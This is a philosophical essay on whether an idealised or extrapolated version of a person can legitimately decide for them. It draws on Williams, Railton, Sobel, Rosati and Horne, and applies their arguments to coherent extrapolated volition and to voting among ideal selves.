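# Can an extrapolated version of a person legitimately represent the original?

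## What it means for another version of you to speak for you

An extrapolated self is the version of a person that would result from specified changes, such as more knowledge, more time to think or a chosen change of character. Several proposals in ethics, medicine and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) would let such a version decide on the person's behalf. The best known in alignment is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004), in which a powerful AI would do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. All of these proposals depend on the claim that the extrapolated self can legitimately speak for the original, the person as they are now. Legitimacy here means having authority by right, not only having power or being correct. But the extrapolated self might instead be a wiser stranger who started out as the same person.

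### From a mistaken drink to a different man

The simplest example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams finds it natural to say that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does. If he drinks it, his desire and his false belief will explain why, and he will have acted rationally relative to that belief. But he wants to drink what is in the bottle only because of his mistake, and petrol cannot satisfy his desire for gin.

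People readily say what this man would want if he knew. An idealisation is the set of changes that is supposed to make an extrapolated self a better judge than the original. Here the only change is that the man learns one fact about a bottle, and everything he cares about stays the same.

Suppose instead that the bottle does hold gin, but the man doesn't know that heavy drinking killed a grandfather he never met. Williams is more cautious about facts like this. Unless the unknown fact bears fairly closely on the action, he thinks we should say only that the man would have a reason if he knew it. Now suppose the man knows all the facts but has never imagined what ten more years of such evenings would be like, and when he does, he loses the desire to drink. Williams counts this as deliberation too, because imagination can remove desires as well as create them. Suppose the man then acquires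 a taste for dry wine and finds gin coarse, comes to believe that drinking is wrong, and becomes cautious, solitary and bored by the friends he used to drink with. He would also refuse the gin, and he too began as the drinker at the bar, but it is no longer clear that his refusal is the drinker's answer.

Williams draws no line at which the answer stops being the man's own. He writes that there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". He doesn't see this as a problem for a theory of reasons, because it shows only that "he has a reason" covers a wider and vaguer range of states than one might have supposed. The vagueness is more troubling when somebody must act on the answer, because whoever draws the line then decides what the man drinks.

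Williams does say that people can acquire a new desire in the wrong way. He takes the case of Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story, whose family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no deliberation from his present motives would lead him to enlist. His family's moving rhetoric might still persuade him both to want to serve and to believe that he had a reason to. The later Owen would sincerely endorse enlisting, but that would not show that his family were right that he had a reason to enlist when he refused, because moving rhetoric can change people's minds whether or not they had a reason to change them.

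### Evidence, advice and authority

In the petrol case, where a man is about to drink petrol by mistake, we imagine his better-informed self only to work out what he already wants. A stranger who knocks the glass out of his hand acts on this evidence of what he wants and doesn't need the better-informed self's permission. The ease of this case therefore supports using an extrapolated self as evidence of what the original wants. It leaves open whether such a self could also advise the original by giving them reasons, or have the authority to decide for them.

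We can't tell what an extrapolated version of a person would advise just from what that version would choose for itself. The version of the drinker who finds gin coarse will choose wine for himself. That choice is some evidence of where the drinker's tastes might go, but not of what that version would recommend to a man who still enjoys gin and has one free evening.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes explains how advice can gain authority. Someone who commands expects obedience simply because he wills it, while someone who counsels argues from the benefit to the hearer. Hobbes concludes that nobody can be obliged to follow counsel, since the harm of ignoring it falls on the hearer. But if the hearer covenants to follow the counsel, it takes on the nature of a command because of that promise, regardless of how good the advice is.

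The political philosopher David Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy." In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he imagines someone who claims power over everyone else because his opinions about legislation are correct, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund thinks the inference needs a further premise, and that the obvious one, that whoever knows best has a right to rule, is implausible. If it were true, we could find out whether Catholics had a right to govern everyone else simply by finding out whether Catholicism was true. He instead requires that a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken, could accept the claim to expertise. In a follow-up, Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he adds that his question isn't rhetorical, since in some cases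 it has a satisfactory answer.

On Joseph Raz's "service conception", as Fabienne Peter (2019) explains in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, an authority is legitimate if it enables people to comply better with the reasons that already apply to them. An extrapolated self seems to meet this condition, because it is specified to understand the original's reasons better than the original does. Stephen Darwall objects with the case of a financial expert who knows how you should save for retirement. Even if you would do best by treating her word as binding, she has no right to give you orders, because you are not accountable to her. Raz concedes that expertise is not sufficient, but replies that it matters to practical authority when combined with other considerations, such as a need for coordination, which is absent when a man is choosing a drink.

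Peter thinks that expertise can be one ground of political authority. She argues that people hold themselves accountable to the truth in what they believe, and that some truths concern what they have reason to do. But she adds that political questions are often so complex that people can validly contest anyone's claim to be the expert. If the same holds within one life, the self who has read the label has a stronger claim to speak for the original than the self with new values, because nobody disputes what petrol is, while the drinker may well dispute that a teetotaller knows more about how to live.

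According to *Authority and Expertise*, when an expert's authority is supposed to make up for someone's poor judgement, it depends on whether a policy of obeying the expert would lead the person into much the same problems. This is a further difficulty for an extrapolated self, because a man who cannot tell gin from petrol may be no better at telling a faithful extrapolation of himself from a faulty one.

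### Acting in someone's name

Political theorists who ask how one party comes to act in another's name usually start with Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises. Pitkin defines representing as making present again. The view she calls formalistic has two parts. Authorisation is how a representative obtains their standing, for instance through an election. Accountability is the ability of the represented to punish the representative or make them respond. Other views concern how closely the representative resembles the represented, whether the represented accept the representative as a symbol, and whether the representative's actions serve their interests.

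Someone can resemble a person and serve their interests well without being their representative. An elected member who does the job badly is still the representative, and a neighbour with the same background and better ideas does not replace them. An extrapolated self is in the neighbour's position. It may resemble the original closely and favour what is good for them, but the original did not appoint it and cannot dismiss it.

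Other people may still treat an extrapolated self as the original's voice. Wendy Salkin describes how audiences turn someone into an informal representative by treating what that person says as the word of a whole group, sometimes without the speaker's knowledge. She insists that this gives the speaker influence over the audience but is not authorisation, since the group need not have granted anything. Relatives or doctors who take "what she would really want" as a patient's own word may similarly give an extrapolated self influence.

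An extrapolated self is also hard to hold accountable. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes accountability by sanction from accountability as giving an account, in which representatives explain what they did and why. Nobody can vote an extrapolated self out of office, because it is hypothetical. But whoever works out its verdict could still explain that verdict and answer questions about it. Mansbridge calls this two-way exchange deliberative accountability.

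A representative must also know whether to act as a delegate, who carries out the present wishes of the represented, or as a trustee, who judges independently. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrifices his judgement to their opinion "betrays, instead of serving you". An extrapolated self cannot be a pure delegate, because idealising is meant to produce answers that the original does not now give. Its defenders therefore treat it as something like Burke's trustee, and the trusteeship solution, a proposal for choosing among many ideal selves, is named after that role. But Burke claimed freedom of judgement within an office that voters had given him, so his argument does not support a self-appointed trustee.

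Pitkin thought that both sides of this debate were partly right. The representative must really act, and the represented must in some sense be acting through them. She concludes that a representative promotes the interest of people who can judge for themselves, and does so in a way they do not object to. Their wishes need not direct every act, but must be "potentially there and potentially relevant". Andrew Rehfeld divides the contrast into three parts: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgement they rely on, and how responsive they are to sanctions. An extrapolated self could therefore have a trustee's freedom of judgement and still be responsive to the original's sanctions, depending on how people set up the arrangement.

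### Being the same person and having the right to decide

Even if an extrapolated self is you, that does not settle whether it has the right to decide for you without being appointed. Philosophers discuss two relations between a person at different times that seem relevant here, but neither settles the question. Numerical identity means being one and the same person, as the child in a photograph is the same person as the pensioner holding it. Psychological continuity means being connected by chains of memory, intention and character. You at seventy will be the same person as you at thirty, and may know much more about marriage, but if your older self could send back a message forbidding your wedding, the registrar would have no duty to obey it. A lawyer you appoint can sign a contract that binds you, despite being a different person with none of your memories.

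Hobbes explains the lawyer's position by defining authority as the right to do an action. A deputy holds that right by commission from the person it belongs to, and binds that person as far as the commission goes, "but no further". Hobbes also describes the reverse case, in which someone who has lost the use of reason is still the same person but can't authorise anything. A guardian acts for him, with authority from whoever has the right to govern him, and he can count as the author of the guardian's acts only if he recovers and judges them reasonable.

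Identity matters in ordinary life because it gives people the right to settle their own affairs. But when two stages of one life disagree, identity supports both equally. It doesn't support a merely hypothetical self in the same way, because a self that will never exist is not a later stage of that life.

A better link may be the original's ability to recognize, through reasoning they accept, why the extrapolated self speaks for them. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Nir Ben-Moshe asks why people should resent the values of their own ideal self less than a stranger's. He answers that interference is easier to justify if the person could come to endorse that self by deliberating from their current values. A blow on the head or a nonrational conversion might also produce that endorsement, but would not respect the person's rational capacities.

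Ben-Moshe gives the example of Mr. R., who has been paralysed in a riding accident and asks for his ventilator to be disconnected. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his condition. A doctor who refuses the request can argue that Mr. R. could still reason his way back to his old values. Ben-Moshe limits this argument by saying that if Mr. R. talks the matter through over an extended period and still prefers to die, his physicians should concede that this may be what he really wants.

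### Five questions for comparing cases

These distinctions suggest five things to ask wherever someone proposes that one version of a person should decide for another.

1. Who authorised the representative? The original may have done so, or a court, or nobody. Hypothetical consent, the agreement that a person would give under stated conditions, is not an act of authorisation, and it proves little if only the extrapolated self would give it.
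2. Can the original recognise it? A person who has not yet followed the reasoning is in a different position from one who never could.
3. By what process did it come to differ? Learning a fact, imagining a future and giving in to the Wingraves' rhetoric can all change what someone wants.
4. Can the original object or withdraw? An objection has no force if the representative may dismiss it as one more product of the ignorance that idealisation is meant to cure.
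5. Whose interests does it serve? Hobbes's first condition for a good counsellor is that his ends not conflict with those of the person he counsels. A teetotal version of the drinker might favour whatever turns the drinker into him.

These questions are a working frame for comparison, not an established theory, and they have no agreed weights. A representative can do well on some and badly on others. A lawyer does well on authorisation and withdrawal even if her client never follows her reasoning. The drinker's better-informed self has no authorisation, but this hardly matters, because the drinker would agree with it after sniffing the glass. The cautious, solitary man who would refuse the same drink has no authorisation either, and the drinker might listen to him at length and still disagree.

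## The fully informed adviser

Philosophers have used better-informed selves mainly to define well-being, meaning what is good for a person. They start from the fact that people often want things that turn out badly for them. David Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Wanting the marriage doesn't make it good for her. Many writers, including Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Richard Brandt, concluded that a person's good depends on what they would want if they were fully informed. Ideal adviser theories define that good by the advice the informed self would give the actual person. Such an adviser looks like a strong candidate for authority over the original, because it knows everything relevant and its advice concerns the original's good.

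### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country. Lonnie craves a tall glass of milk because he wants something familiar that will settle his stomach. He is homesick, but he is also dehydrated and can't tell this from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen his dehydration. Clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even help with the homesickness.

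Lonnie-Plus is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings. He knows what milk would do to Lonnie, how distasteful Lonnie would find the clear fluids, and what would happen if the dehydration continued. He might therefore want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

Railton's theory, put informally, is that a person's good is "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing". The formal version compares a person A with A+, who is A with full information, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about means to ends. We ask A+ what he would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if he were in A's actual condition and circumstances, rather than what he wants for himself. A+ bases his answer on particular facts about A, such as A's constitution, tastes and situation. Those facts give A what Railton calls an objective interest,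 and something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy an objective interest of A's. "Good" here means good for A, whether or not it is morally right.

On this theory, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the state of his body and the effects of the available drinks, not because Lonnie-Plus wants them for him. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to a physicist who knows all the relevant laws and conditions and gives a one-in-five chance to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium. The physics explains why she gives that number, not the other way round. In Hobbes's terms, Lonnie-Plus can only counsel, because his will adds nothing to the reasons he reports.

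Railton also describes Tad, a traveller who is just as ill but wants clear fluids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless, and we can explain the difference by saying that Tad's wants fitted his interests better. The explanation holds even if Tad chose his drink by luck. It also doesn't depend on what Lonnie believes, since he could be convinced that milk was good for him and still feel no better after drinking it.

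Railton expects people to care about what they would want for themselves with full information. He thinks that someone who became vividly convinced that full reflection did not support a desire would feel this as a count against acting on it, even if the desire remained. He allows that this response may be "merely psychological" and that it may not be required by reason or logic. Lonnie would probably respond this way, because he already wants his stomach to settle and is only mistaken about what would settle it.

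### Why the informed self advises instead of choosing

In an earlier form of the theory, something is good for you if you would want it once you were fully informed. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, 2013) illustrates the problem with this. If you want to see a film, it may be good for you to look up the session times. But your fully informed self already knows the times and has no desire to look them up, so the earlier form implies that looking them up isn't good for you. The adviser form implies that it is, because your informed self would want you to check the times, given that you don't know them. Railton makes the same point about knowledge in general. A+, the fully informed version of A, wants no more information because he has all there is, but he might well want to want more if he were in A's place.

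The informed self may also have tastes that the original lacks. Yonatan Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoyed proving complicated theorems. That self's desire to tackle a hard problem has little to do with what would make the labourer's life good. An adviser who knows the labourer's abilities and tastes could want to prove theorems himself but want something else for the labourer.

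But Shemmer points out that people can want things for others without wanting what is good for them. John's desire that his neighbour clean their shared path more often is evidence of John's goals, not of the neighbour's good. If an informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard work for the original, we would conclude that he had a perverse wish to see the original suffer. The adviser form therefore depends on the adviser's goodwill, which neither full information nor skill at reaching one's own goals guarantees. A defender could require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means aiming at someone's well-being, so the definition of well-being would be circular.

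Railton's partial answer is that A+ is supposed to imagine being in A's position, with A's body and circumstances, and so to be choosing for himself in a worse situation. But he admits that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside his own present desires while doing this. He compares the difficulty to measuring preferences, where even asking people to reflect on what they want can change what they say. He thinks this calls for caution in attributing interests to people, but doesn't think it makes those interests unreal. It is a practical problem for anyone who wants to act on an adviser's verdict, because the information that improves the adviser's grasp of the facts may also make him a less reliable judge of the person.

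### Whether the original has reason to listen

Connie Rosati doubts that people must care what a fully informed adviser wants for them. According to Kurt Norlin's (1995) review of her *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, she requires a person's good to connect with what that person cares about. Someone who freely points out her friends' faults may lack the empathy her adviser needs to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them. The adviser might then want her to be gentler, but she might not be moved at all. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to.

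Changing the adviser's question doesn't remove this difficulty. The adviser can allow for the blunt friend's circumstances and lack of empathy, but still recommends gentleness partly out of a concern the friend doesn't share. According to Shemmer, Rosati thinks the friend might object that the fully informed person is "not really her". But Rosati doesn't require the adviser to be the same person in the ordinary sense. She would accept the adviser's authority as long as its standpoint addresses the concerns that led people to seek a wider view. Lonnie-Plus passes this test because Lonnie wants to know what will settle his stomach. The blunt friend may have no concern that her adviser's view would address.

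Rosati also objects that theories like Railton's identify a person with her current motivations, even though people can hold ideals that conflict with those motivations. Gerald Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that we can treat a person's ideals as part of her motivations. This reply helps only if the blunt friend already wishes she were kinder, because that wish gives her a reason of her own to listen to an empathetic adviser.

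Shemmer describes a harder case, in which the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the available information permits but does not require. The informed self now wants the original to convert too. Converting would be unreasonable from the original's point of view, even once the original knows that the informed self wants it. Neither has made a factual mistake, and the informed self meets every condition Railton sets. But the facts do not settle whether to convert, so knowing more of them gives the informed self no better claim than the original to decide.

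### Lives that one person cannot compare

Rosati also argues that the idea of a fully informed adviser is incoherent, whereas the objections so far have allowed that one could exist. As Norlin presents her argument, some choices are about what sort of person to become, and a person can fully appreciate each option only if they are already a certain sort of person. For example, someone might choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no character of its own on which to base a preference. Choosing between flavours of ice cream doesn't raise this problem, because eating one flavour doesn't change your tastes.

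In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel also calls the full-information approach "unworkable". One of his examples, which he recalls in his 2009 paper, is a first kiss. To compare all your possible first kisses, an adviser would need to know what each would be like for you. But after several kisses, the adviser can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone. According to Sobel, Don Loeb argued in 1995 that nobody could have a perfect forecast of every option in a person's life.

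Sobel considers amnesia as a way around this. In Muehlhauser and Williamson's description, the adviser lives one life, forgets it so that it doesn't influence the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life, alongside many others, may be very different from having lived it. The adviser might then judge a quiet life by standards learned in an adventurous one. The process might also drive the adviser insane. Stipulating that the adviser stays sane may not help, because anyone similar enough to the original to speak for them might go mad.

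Making the extrapolated person an adviser does not avoid this problem, because an adviser has to know what the lives are like before recommending one. A better reply is that the adviser can know this without living them. Railton gives A+ unlimited imagination, and Lonnie-Plus can know how unpleasant Lonnie would find the clear fluids without drinking any. This is believable for a drink, but much less so for a whole life that would change what someone cares about.

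Norlin also replies by requiring less information. He thinks Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine a fully informed adviser raises vexing problems, and that her arguments don't apply to theories on which a person needs to know only what she is capable of knowing. Sobel likewise notes that Williams asked only that people be free of false beliefs, and that the philosopher David Lewis asked only for accurate imagination. Lonnie, for example, needs to learn about one illness and two drinks. An adviser who knows less is easier to imagine, and the original is more likely to be able to follow its reasoning.

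Sobel's remaining objection concerns an adviser who has grown used to a much better existence. Muehlhauser and Williamson compare this adviser to someone contemplating their own life after an accident that caused severe mental damage. The loss might make the damaged life seem not worth living, even if it would seem tolerable to someone who had never known anything else. An adviser with perfect knowledge might likewise decide that the original would be better off dead. Sobel accepts that death may sometimes be good for a person, but he objects to a verdict that comes from comparing the original's life with the adviser's own. Railton's instruction to imagine being in A's place is the natural defence, but it fails if A+ can't set aside what he has become used to.

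David Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) raises a different objection, about how the adviser learns the facts. On Brandt's theory, a person repeatedly brings the relevant information vividly to mind and sees which desires survive, a process Brandt calls cognitive psychotherapy. In his example, a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles should ask whether he would prefer the new post after this process. Velleman objects that there is more than one vivid way to present the same facts, and that what people want depends on the presentation as well as the facts. The professor might still want to go after learning about the traffic from a table of average journey times, but not after watching an hour of film from inside a stationary car. Both presentations are accurate, and the requirement of full information gives no reason to prefer either.

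An adviser's recommendations could vary in the same way. Railton hopes that we can work out what A+ would want by adding up many small changes in belief, each with a fairly predictable effect on desire. He says this works only if the order of the changes doesn't matter in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'". Velleman's argument is a reason to think the order does matter. Lonnie's case is again easy, because no honest description of dehydration would make milk seem like a good idea. In the professor's case, whoever decides how he learns the facts may also decide where he ends up living.

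### Whether there is any reason to idealise

David Enoch argues that many of these theorists have no good reason to use an informed self. He is criticizing subjectivism, the view that things are good for people because they want them. According to Sobel, Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) compares desires to the reading on a watch. We repair a watch because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be correct, and we would have no such reason to repair the watch. Similarly, if wanting something makes it good, it is unclear why we should improve our desires first. Subjectivists could say that informed desires are a better guide to what is good, but then things would be good independently of our desires, which subjectivism denies.

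Defenders of idealisation might reply that they appeal to informed desires because these give more plausible answers. Enoch thinks this makes idealisation ad hoc, because many theories could give the same answers and a good theory needs something else in its favour. Defenders might also point out that people who are unsure whether something would be good for them try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks the best explanation is that people assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to discover. He exempts philosophers who say that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer a replacement. Sobel notes that this is a large exception, because Railton, Brandt and Lewis all present their views in that spirit.

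Sobel's main reply is that a desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing as it really is. Information shows people what they are choosing between. He illustrates this with a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers cleanse the person's palate between flavours, vary the order and keep everyone from knowing which flavour is which. They have a principled reason for each precaution, because they want the person to get right what each flavour tastes like, although none of them thinks that one flavour is the right one to prefer.

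Enoch also claims that subjectivists want a person's good to engage the person as they actually are, and that only actual desires can do this. Sobel finds this implausible. If you would love butter pecan ice cream once you tried it, it suits you now, even though you don't yet want it. Travellers ask local people where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse their advice on the grounds that any desire it produced would be alien. Sobel adds that people are sometimes alienated from the desires they already have, so relying on actual desires doesn't guarantee that a person's good will engage them.

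The reply works well for Lonnie, who wants milk because he wrongly thinks it will settle his stomach. But it justifies only changes that give people a more accurate view of their options. It doesn't justify giving the adviser a new faith or a new character. It also makes Sobel's own earlier objection more pressing. He says an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it can't promise a perfect forecast, and in 1994 he argued that full information couldn't promise one. Enoch was not persuaded, and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey thinks both sides have overlooked that idealisation can play quite different roles in a subjectivist theory. He believes subjectivists should idealise people's attitudes, but not in the way most of them do.

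In simple cases we may not need an informed self. Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel discusses, counts only what people actually want for its own sake and the facts about what would satisfy it. On that view, it is enough that Lonnie wants to feel better and that clear fluids will make him feel better, and what an imaginary Lonnie would say doesn't matter. Railton suggests that a good enough theory of how desires vary with beliefs could make it unnecessary to refer to A+. We need the informed self only when information would change what a person wants for its own sake, and those are the cases in which the original is most likely to dispute its advice.

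### From a definition to a procedure

Muehlhauser and Williamson ask whether these objections also apply to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). They argue that working out humanity's CEV might require at least partly working out each individual's, which they call Personal CEV. An ideal adviser theory defines what is good for someone, so it must give a clear and plausible answer in every case. Personal CEV resembles such a theory, but it is a method an AI could use to find out what is good for someone, so it only needs to be reasonably accurate.

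They think this makes some of Sobel's objections less serious, depending on the method. In one method they consider, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI simulates many versions of a person, which start from different times in the person's life and develop along different paths. Some of these versions then form a parliament, where they vote and trade with one another. This deals with another of Sobel's 1994 objections, that a person's informed selves at different ages may give conflicting advice, because the parliament can reach a joint decision. The method also needs no amnesia, since no single version lives every life.

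The parliament also has weaknesses, as Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledge. Its members might still look down on the original's limited life and vote to end it. None of them has experienced enough to compare their own life with all the others. If most of the possible lives would drive the person insane, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". And if the simulations are detailed enough, their creators may have moral responsibilities towards them.

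Muehlhauser and Williamson say they would consider themselves better informed about their values if they knew how their own parliament of extrapolated selves had voted. This is reasonable, because the vote can be useful evidence even if it is imperfect. Letting a powerful AI act on the vote is a much larger step, because the original has to live with any mistake. Although every member began as the original, the original elected none of them, and someone else has to decide which ones get a seat.

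### When Lonnie still wants the milk

Suppose Lonnie orders his milk from a waiter who recognises the signs of dehydration. The waiter explains what milk will do, and Lonnie changes his order. He then acts on the informed view without anyone needing authority over him, because he can check the waiter's reasoning against something he already wanted.

Lonnie might understand the explanation, believe it and order the milk anyway. On Railton's theory the clear fluids would still be better for him, because the facts about his body don't depend on whether he agrees. This lets the theory explain how people can be wrong about their own good. It also means that Lonnie's refusal isn't evidence that the waiter is mistaken, so if being right entitled the waiter to decide, Lonnie's refusal would have no effect. Railton's theory is about what is good for people, not who may enforce it. He accepts that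 some people may have objective interests in things that others find repulsive, such as cruelty, and an informed adviser's correct report of such an interest would not entitle anyone to satisfy it.

Shemmer gives autonomy a small protection by limiting the informed self to advice that it could in principle justify to the original, or at least to someone the original has good reason to trust. Advice that fails this test, he writes, "loses its status as advice and becomes an imposition". The advice that Lonnie drink clear fluids passes the test easily. But a waiter who took away his milk and forced him to drink water would still be imposing on him, however good the justification, because Lonnie can accept the whole argument about his health without letting someone else decide what he drinks.

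Lonnie could give someone else authority over this choice if he wanted to. Suppose he had asked a friend that morning to keep him away from milk, whatever he said later. When he reached for the glass, she would have some standing to move it out of his way, even if she turned out to be wrong about the dehydration.

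## Choosing among many ideal selves

Theories of the fully informed adviser usually assume that each person has only one such adviser. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, argues that most people have many, who disagree with one another. If so, it is hard to see how one of them could represent the original when others, equally qualified, would advise her differently.

Alex Horne writes for subjectivists, who think that what people have reason to do depends on what they want. The philosopher Joshua Gert suggested that subjectivists get more definite answers than their opponents, because desires seem to vary in strength along a single scale. Horne replies that this advantage disappears once we idealise people's desires. Idealisation removes some options, such as a career in sport for someone who would find the training boring and the crowds frightening. But it adds others, because on most theories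 that idealise desires, a person has some reason to try anything they would love if they knew what it was like, such as a kiwi fruit or a particular career.

### Greenie's possible lives

Horne's main example is a woman he calls Greenie. She wants health, happiness, intellectual stimulation, enriching experiences and meaningful relationships, and she has a very strong desire to protect the environment. She might do equally well as a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist in New York or a banker in Brussels who invests in green technology.

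Greenie might also do well as an eco-terrorist. She could find the planning absorbing, make close friends among the other terrorists and feel an overwhelming sense of purpose. An objectivist, who thinks that some reasons don't depend on what anyone wants, can rule this life out because it involves killing people. A subjectivist can't appeal to that reason unless it has some basis in Greenie's desires. Full information need not rule the life out either, since as a terrorist she may have all her facts right.

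If a single ideal self could appreciate all these lives and found them equally attractive, it would have no grounds for recommending one over another. If no single self could appreciate them all, Greenie would have several ideal selves with different ideas of what is best for her. Horne expects the conservationist and the marine biologist to get along. But the terrorist would despise the conservationist's comfortable life, and the terrorist's violence would horrify the conservationist. Each developed from Greenie's own values, and there is no further point of view from which to compare them.

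Greenie has even more ideal selves if idealisation can drop some of her desires. The banker might ruin her health but think her success in protecting the environment more than makes up for it. Horne considers this a reasonable trade. Greenie might also want to look after her elderly parents and help the working poor in her home town, but few people could do all of these things in one life. Horne concludes that a person has as many ideal selves as there are consistent sets of desires to start from, and that a set can contain a single desire.

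Joe Carlsmith (2021) points out in *On the limits of idealized values* that the order in which people learn things can also produce different selves. In ordinary life you might happen to meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency, and end up living in Delaware and reading Seneca. Carlsmith thinks idealised reflection may depend on similar accidents, even if every version of you eventually learns the same facts. In his 2004 proposal, Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread". Carlsmith adds that if some of the facts can't determine what to want for its own sake, all of the facts can't either. For example, Greenie could know everything about coral reefs and her parents' health and still be torn between them.

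### The self closest to the original

Perhaps Greenie should listen to the ideal self that keeps the most of her present values. A similar rule for choosing between two equally coherent scientific theories is to prefer the one that changes fewer of our existing beliefs. If Greenie now hates violence, this rule would probably exclude the terrorist.

Horne doubts that the rule would leave only one self. We could count the values each self keeps, or weigh them by strength, by how long Greenie has held them, or by what else follows from them. These measures may rank the selves differently, and several selves may tie on any of them.

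Horne also thinks the rule of choosing the closest ideal self is mistaken, even if it does pick out one self. Idealising was meant to correct people's present views, so it is odd to favour a self for staying close to them. Someone who starts with many false beliefs should expect their ideal selves to look unfamiliar. He says the closest self is no more truly Greenie than the others, since each is Greenie with full information and faultless reasoning.

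Horne argues that a self that starts from one value can acquire many others by working out what supports it and what follows from it, so a defender of the closest self can't assume it is a fuller person than a fanatic with one cause. And if Greenie doesn't care whether her life is rich and varied, a subjectivist can't use richness to choose for her. Elegance and simplicity don't help either. If they are part of what makes a self ideal, every ideal self already has them, and if they aren't, we need some other reason to think they should matter to Greenie.

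These are good arguments against using closeness to decide what is best for Greenie, but they are less convincing about who may speak for her. Horne grants that the closest self's authority seems "both more legitimate and less demanding", and that people may find it easier to understand what such a self wants. Greenie could reasonably prefer a representative she can understand, even if the others are just as wise. But that would be a reason for her to choose the closest self, which has no more authority than the others until she does.

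### Putting it to a vote

The first of Horne's two solutions is democratic. Each ideal self gets one vote, and Greenie should do whatever they decide together. He discusses several voting rules without working through a vote on Greenie's career, so here is an invented one. Seven ideal selves rank three lives:

| Number of selves | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | terrorist | scientist | conservationist |
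| 2 | conservationist | scientist | terrorist |
| 2 | scientist | conservationist | terrorist |

Under plurality rule, the option with the most first choices wins, so Greenie should become a terrorist. But four of the seven selves rank that life last, so it loses 4 to 3 against either of the other lives in a head-to-head vote. Voting theorists call an option that loses every such vote a Condorcet loser, and Horne mentions that plurality rule sometimes elects one.

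A Borda count uses each voter's full ranking. With *n* options, each voter gives *n* − 1 points to their first choice, *n* − 2 to their second, and so on down to zero. With three lives, the points are 2, 1 and 0. The scientist gets 3 points from the first group, 2 from the second and 4 from the third, for a total of 9. The terrorist gets 6, all from the first group. The conservationist also gets 6, with 4 from the second group and 2 from the third. By this count, Greenie should become a scientist.

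This fits Horne's hunch that the more radical selves would tend to cancel each other out and leave the "sensible centre". He connects the hunch with the median voter theorem, which applies when the options can be arranged along a line and voters like an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. The middle voter's favourite then beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. In the example, the line could run from conservationist to scientist to terrorist, and the middle voter favours the scientist. Horne doubts that real careers fit on such a line, and asks why extremity should be the measure anyway.

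If four more selves rank the lives as the first group does, the terrorist beats the scientist in the Borda count by 14 points to 13. The terrorist also has seven of the eleven first choices, and the middle voter is now one of the terrorist's supporters. With only two extra selves, the terrorist would have a majority of first choices, five of nine, but the scientist would still win the Borda count by 11 points to 10.

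If Greenie has one ideal self for each consistent set of starting desires, the number of voters depends on how finely we divide those sets, so it can change even if she doesn't. Five terrorist selves who differ only in their taste in music could count as five voters or one. We don't know where the sensible centre is until we know how to count selves.

Somebody also has to choose the voting rule. Carlsmith observes that people who propose votes or parliaments among idealised copies of a person rarely describe the procedure in detail. He doubts that anyone could show one procedure to be best without relying on value judgements. The selves can't settle this by voting, because they would need a rule for that vote too. The choice of what to combine also matters, because a plain ranking leaves out how much more a voter wants the first option than the second. Pettigrew (2017), in *Choosing for Changing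 Selves*, treats decisions by people whose values change as a problem of this kind, and considers combining their preferences, value functions, or degrees of belief and utilities.

Horne takes the technical problems seriously. Arrow's theorem shows that no way of combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, and some lives may be impossible to rank. But he is fairly confident that voting theorists could find a workable procedure.

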